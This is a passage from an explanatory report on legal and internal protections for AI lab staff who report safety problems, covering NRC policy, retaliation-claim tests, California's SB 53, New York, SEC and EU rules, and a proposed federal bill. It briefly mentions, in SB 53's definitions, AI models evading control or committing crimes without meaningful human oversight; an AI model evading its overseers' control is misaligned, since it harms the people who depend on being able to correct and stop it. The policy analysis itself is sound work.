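American nuclear plants have had many of these arrangements for decades. In 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement asking plant operators to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which workers feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The policy is meant to prevent companies from punishing workers for their views. The NRC encourages plants to have an employee concerns programme for people who don't want to go through their own manager. It also suggests a holding period, during which the company can continue the pay and benefits of a worker who alleges retaliation, without admitting that she is right, until the claim has been investigated.

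The statement isn't binding, but a separate regulation forbids retaliation, and the NRC can fine companies that break it. The NRC also stations its own inspectors at operating plants, where workers can talk to them, and publishes the number of allegations it receives about each plant.

The policy's record is mixed. Workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation, and later in 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an independent team to oversee how it handled their concerns. Two of the three reactors eventually restarted. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant's owner concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety. As late as 2016, the NRC warned the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free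 to raise concerns.

After 20 years, the policy had not stopped managers from frightening their staff. It may have made this rarer, but nobody can tell without comparable plants that operated without the policy. The NRC was able to find the problem at Watts Bar and report it publicly because it had legal powers and people on site, which a lab that copied only the policy statement would not have.

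### What these procedures cost

A fair investigation might take a month, and a lab that suspects a spy can't wait that long to protect its model weights. It can cut off the person's access within minutes and decide about punishment later, provided that the suspension is paid and has a time limit. Waivers can also be urgent. If Tarn has to release a fix during a cyberattack, skipping a test may be safer. The chief executive should be able to grant the waiver first and record it in the register within a few days, much as public companies do with ethics waivers.

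Confidentiality and fairness conflict more directly. An accused employee needs the details of the charge, but those details may reveal who reported her. Evidence from another source sometimes solves this. When the Tarn engineer reports that a colleague recorded a failed safety test as a pass, investigators can rerun the test and question the colleague about the result without mentioning the engineer. If the only evidence is one person's memory of a conversation, investigators may be unable to protect both the reporter and the accused.

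Some accusations will be false. An employee might invent a safety complaint to avoid being fired for poor work or to delay a rival team's launch. An independent investigator and an appeal protect the accused, including executives. Punishing people whenever their complaints turn out to be wrong would also deter honest complaints, so a lab should punish only those who knew their claims were false.

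The worst outcome may be a full set of procedures that never changes a decision, because staff might trust the company for a while and take more risks in reporting to it. One warning sign is an appeal panel that always agrees with management. If one in ten of the decisions it reviewed were wrong and it caught every mistake, the chance of it upholding 40 in a row would be about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). With only five appeals, the chance would be 59%, so a small lab could learn little from its own record.

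Internal auditors could test for uneven enforcement more quickly by writing up an invented case twice, once with a vice president as the offender and once with a junior critic of the company, and giving the two versions to different members of the disciplinary panel. With enough cases, a consistent difference in the recommended penalties would show that rank or viewpoint was affecting the decisions. The test would not depend on a real employee being treated unfairly.

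## Laws that protect AI staff who report

A company can write fair disciplinary rules and still ignore them. Laws against retaliation let an employee take the dispute to a court or a government department, which can order the company to pay her or give her back her job. Her protection depends on who she is, what she reported and whom she told, and it has large gaps for AI staff.

### How a retaliation claim works

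An American employee who claims retaliation usually has to prove that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer knew about it, that the employer then took adverse action against her, such as firing, demoting or threatening her, and that the disclosure helped to cause that action. A protected disclosure is a report of a kind the law covers, made to someone the law allows her to tell. The employer can answer that it had a legitimate reason and would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

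Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes the second requirement harder to meet. If the Tarn engineer reports the altered test record without giving her name, and Tarn fires her a month later, the company can reply that nobody knew the report was hers.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether an employer acted against an employee because of her report. Under a but-for test, she has to show that the employer would probably not have acted if she had kept quiet. Federal courts apply this test to retaliation claims under the main federal law on workplace discrimination. Under a contributing-factor test, she only has to show that her report probably played some part. The employer then has to prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have acted anyway. That standard is stricter than "more likely than not" and has no official percentage, but 75% can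 serve as an illustration.

Suppose a biosecurity tester at Tarn tells the review panel that the company released a model with one test unfinished. Five weeks later, Tarn fires her for emailing unreleased results to her personal account, which she did. Four colleagues who did the same that year got reminders, but unlike her, none of them had already been warned for another security lapse. Her manager wrote in a message that she had been difficult ever since she went to the panel.

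A jury thinks there is an 80% chance that her report influenced the decision and, because of the earlier warning, a 60% chance that Tarn would have fired her anyway. She loses under the but-for test, since there is only a 40% chance that keeping quiet would have saved her job. She wins under the contributing-factor test, because 80% is enough to prove her part of the case and Tarn needs more than 60% to prove the defense.

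| Evidence about the four colleagues | Chance Tarn would have fired her anyway | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All got reminders, and she had no earlier warning | 10% | She wins | She wins |
| All got reminders, but she had an earlier warning | 60% | She loses | She wins |
| Tarn fired all four | 90% | She loses | She loses |

The choice of test therefore matters when the comparison with colleagues is unclear, as it often is, because two cases are seldom identical. Breaking the rule doesn't defeat her claim under either test. If Tarn fires only those rule-breakers who have also complained, the complaint is a but-for cause of her firing, just as the email is. A lawsuit also lets her lawyers demand the records of how Tarn treated the other four. Outsiders have never seen comparable records for the dismissals at OpenAI.

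### California's two laws

California's governor approved SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Its whistleblower provisions use the contributing-factor test and protect a "covered employee", defined in the text published by FindLaw as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from stolen model weights and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. Tarn's biosecurity tester would qualify, but a contractor would not, and a product engineer who happened to notice an altered record might not. An earlier version of the bill covered any employee, according to a California Legislature analysis, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

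A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This threshold is high, though well below the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It would exclude, for example, a model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations.

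The employee can also report a violation of the state's AI law itself, without showing any danger. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, have to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, according to another California Legislature analysis, so an employee can report a breach of the framework as a violation of the law. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an engineer who read the framework reasonably would be protected even if a court later accepted the company's reading instead.

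Covered employees can take these reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The listed recipients do not include journalists or outside groups such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

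SB 53 also lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated, according to FindLaw's text of the law. The judge has to consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" as well as the harm to the employee who asked. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is older and more general. It protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking, and those who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone at the company who can investigate it. It also uses the contributing-factor test. SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of SB 53 under this section. If Tarn is a large developer, its product engineer is therefore protected when she reports that it broke its published framework, but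 not when she reports a serious danger that no law forbids.

### New York, the SEC and the European Union

Since January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is either a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but normally have to make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to the latter. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger.

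The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even if the agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards, much as OpenAI's exit release did. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, and many AI dangers have nothing to do with investors.

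Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. The European Commission's AI Office runs a channel for reports about AI. If a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds. Tarn's tester would therefore not need her manager's message to establish retaliation.

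The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. It covers only breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so a danger alone isn't enough. Member states apply it through their own laws, and an employee in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

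| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the state's AI law | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
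| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Suspected violations and substantial, specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company channels, authorities, sometimes the public |

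### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI staff who report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people at the company with authority to act.

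The bill covers violations of federal law and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It also covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government employees. It lets staff report harm that might happen even if no rule prohibits the conduct. Suppose Tarn plans to release a new model after finding that it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and no statute or framework mentions that ability. An engineer could report the danger without having a violation to cite.

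The phrase still excludes vague fears. In a 2010 case about the head of the U.S. Park Police, a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer reporting a failed biosecurity test could answer those questions fairly well, but one who thinks that AI in general may end badly within a decade would struggle to.

The words about failing to respond may weaken the protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic response. The wording might also leave the first person to report a danger internally unprotected, since a company that has only just heard of a problem has not yet failed to respond. Supporters could say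 that the wording gives companies a fair chance to fix problems, but it would then protect early reports less than late ones, even though early reports are more useful.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employee who thinks her company has retaliated against her would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if she had no final decision after 180 days. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from a law that protects airline workers, so she would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. The company couldn't use a contract to make her waive these rights or go to arbitration first.

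Gitau and colleagues count the bill's time limit for going to court, normally six years, among its strengths. However, the bill adopts the procedures of the airline law, which gives workers only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and doesn't state a different deadline. An employee who waited a year might be too late to file that complaint, which is the first step.

### Gaps in the bill

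The gaps that Gitau and colleagues find in the bill mostly reflect how AI labs work. The bill doesn't cover violations of state law, so someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. It may not cover researchers at outside evaluation groups, because the lab doesn't employ them. It doesn't mention immigration status, although an employee on a work visa who loses her job may have to leave the country. It makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against protected reports but, unlike the SEC's rule, doesn't forbid companies from using agreements that deter reporting.

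The bill also has no specific provision for equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer spent two years out of work before winning her case, double back pay on her salary alone would come to about $1.1 million, roughly what she would have earned in salary and equity together. The doubling would therefore only replace her lost equity, without penalizing the company. If the shares had risen sharply, she would be worse off than if she had stayed silent. Gitau and colleagues suggest counting equity as back pay and adding a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

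They would also presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as California did for some workplace complaints in a 2023 law. This rule would be very broad for safety staff. A researcher who raises a concern once a month on average has about a 95% chance of having raised at least one in any 90-day period. If those concerns were all protected reports, the presumption would apply to nearly every dismissal of such a researcher, though the company could rebut it.

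### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate this means that senators can consider it later, not that they rejected it.

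The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate had apparently not passed one by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version.

The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the act would turn the leading state laws against retaliation into national standards. Roll Call reports that it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* briefing notes that this could displace the state laws on frontier developers but would leave generally applicable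 laws in place. On that reading, SB 53's special protections might disappear, while section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would remain. Staff outside California would gain, but Californian staff could lose protection if the national version were weaker.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers doubt that the draft will pass the House. None of the three proposals is known to have become law as of early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

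### Trade secrets and security

Companies worry that an employee who can lawfully disclose a danger can also disclose a model's design, and that the recipient may not keep it secure. For example, the federal bill would protect a report to any member of Congress, but the member's office may have no secure way to store details of a weak safeguard against biological weapons.

None of the American laws described here gives general permission to publish secrets. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts and lists only official and internal recipients. Sharing a model's design with a safety nonprofit would therefore not be protected, even if the employee's motives were good. An existing federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. It does not mention dangers that break no law, so an employee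 relying on the new standard could be protected from dismissal and still face a trade-secrets claim.

The concern applies more strongly to the proposal by Gitau and colleagues to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent danger. Their proposal excludes classified information from this protection, but not trade secrets. A law could protect only the disclosures needed to give the warning. The EU directive similarly allows people to disclose trade secrets only when they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal a breach.

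### Whether legal protection increases reporting

The evidence comes from outside AI and is mixed. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) and found no sign that employees exposed a larger share after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened their protection. Financial rewards seemed to matter more. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

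Sarbanes-Oxley may have achieved little because it protected few people in practice. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Narrow definitions like SB 53's "covered employee" could also leave few people protected.

Workers appear to report more when retaliation would harm them less. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. This is consistent with the worked example of the reporting decision. But unemployment benefits arrive within weeks, while a retaliation case can take years, and the benefits would barely matter to a researcher with millions of dollars in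 equity.

SB 53 is too new to judge. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual summaries of reports from covered employees. Researchers could learn more by looking at problems found in audits and comparing how often covered employees and colleagues who fall just outside the law's definition reported them, both before and after the law took effect.

### Fairer enforcement or costlier unfairness

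Retaliation law covers only one form of uneven enforcement, which is punishing people for reporting. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. Tarn can therefore legally fire an engineer for an offence it forgives in a vice president, as long as it isn't retaliating or discriminating. Retaliation law also doesn't stop Tarn from enforcing confidentiality more strictly than safety.

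The law can still push a company towards consistency. Under the contributing-factor test, Tarn's best defence is a record showing that it treated everyone who sent such emails alike. It could build that record by checking how it handled similar cases before each dismissal, or by firing everyone who breaks the rule. Either would help in court, but the theories of fairness and the evidence from aviation suggest that staff would react to them very differently.

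A rich company might also fire employees who report and pay the damages. If one in ten of them wins $1.1 million, the average cost is $110,000 per dismissal, about a fifth of the Anthropic engineer's yearly pay. The company could settle those cases confidentially, so colleagues who saw an employee dismissed would never learn that she was compensated.

SB 53's requirement that large labs follow their published frameworks probably does more for fairness than its ban on retaliation. Staff who see a large lab skip a test its framework requires can report a violation of state law, and the attorney general can pursue it even if no one lost a job. The chief executive can't waive this requirement the way they could waive a company rule, although the company can still rewrite the framework.
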